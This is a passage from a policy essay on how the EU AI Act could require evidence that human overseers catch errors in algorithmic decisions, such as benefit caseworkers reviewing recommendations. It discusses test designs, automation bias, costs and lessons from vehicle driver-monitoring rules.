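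Green proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then provide evidence that people can oversee it. Developers would first run quick, cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public, and then run experiments with the professionals who would use the system. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that decisions would improve. It would publish its report for public review and, after adoption, keep monitoring how people used the system.

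Later work applies similar reasoning to the AI Act. Langer and colleagues describe a range of compliance tests, from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether overseers have been trained and whether there is a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed errors, intervened when necessary and overrode the decisions they should have. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by requiring an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

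The AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. The caseworker with 7 minutes per case may be fully aware of the bias but have no time to resist it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that reduces the frequency and severity of harm, including harm introduced by human intervention. An experiment could use this definition. It would rule out office B, where people have the power to override the system and use it regularly. The paper also calls for ways to evaluate whether oversight is effective.

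### Objections to requiring evidence

The most obvious objection is cost. Langer and colleagues warn that experiments need specialists and that one study may not be enough. The expense could be hard on small companies. For a system that affects thousands of people, though, a basic study could be quite cheap. At 7 minutes per case, 30 caseworkers could each review 40 past cases in less than five hours, or 140 hours in total. If 8 of each person's 40 recommendations were wrong, the study would include 240 errors and measure the share caught to within about 6 percentage points, ignoring differences between caseworkers.

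But such a study would probably make the system look better than it is. One recommendation in five would be wrong, compared with one in 20 in the example, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. With a more realistic 2 errors per person, the study would include only 60 errors, and the margin of error would grow to about 13 points. Participants would also know they were being tested. Researchers could check whether the results hold up by hiding test cases in ordinary work.

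Results may not transfer from one office to another, because staff, workloads and types of case differ. It is also unclear how often to repeat a study as software and staff change. The provider could test the system once with representative users, and each deployer could then run a smaller check with its own staff. This would match the Act's division between Articles 14 and 26.

Some decisions also lack an agreed right answer. Benefit rules settle many cases, so an office can construct a test case with a known error. In hiring, though, two competent recruiters may reasonably prefer different candidates, and definitions of fairness can conflict. A hiring study could still test whether reviewers notice factual errors, such as a qualification the system overlooked, but that is only part of their job. Langer and colleagues also see a danger in leaving the standard vague, since a company could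 then justify almost any form of oversight afterwards.

Green's own reservation is that better oversight doesn't make an algorithm legitimate if it violates people's rights even when it is accurate, and may make the algorithm harder to oppose. Defenders of an unjust benefits policy, for example, could cite a study showing that caseworkers catch nearly every departure from it. This is a good reason to decide separately whether to use the system at all, as Green proposed, but not a reason to leave oversight untested.

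### Copying the monitoring or requiring proof

AI regulators could draw two different lessons from the vehicle rules. One is to copy the monitoring, which makes most sense when a person watches a continuous process, may have to act within seconds or minutes, and can leave the system in a safe state. An operator supervising several delivery robots from a control room is a plausible case. The robots could prompt the operator, escalate the prompts, and then pull over if the operator didn't respond. The rules would have to set time limits for each kind of system, because the 18 seconds allowed to a driver who looks away have no special meaning for other systems.

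Copying driver monitoring for people who review separate decisions would mostly add surveillance. It would detect a caseworker who had left the desk, but a caseworker is more likely to stay at the desk and accept a wrong recommendation.

The other lesson is that AI oversight rules should require evidence, which the vehicle rules do not, that ordinary users respond correctly when the system is wrong. This suits most of the uses listed in Annex III better. The EU's drowsiness rule is a better model for this than Regulation 171 because it requires independent participants and sets a pass mark.

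The EU could introduce such a requirement without rewriting Article 14, which already requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". The clause on testing for automation bias could specify who takes part, how often the system's recommendations are wrong, and how to count missed errors and harmful overrides. In its guidelines on Article 26, the Commission could then ask deployers to repeat a smaller version of the test with their own staff. These standards and guidelines are not binding, so providers could try to prove compliance in other ways, but authorities would still have a method to compare those with.
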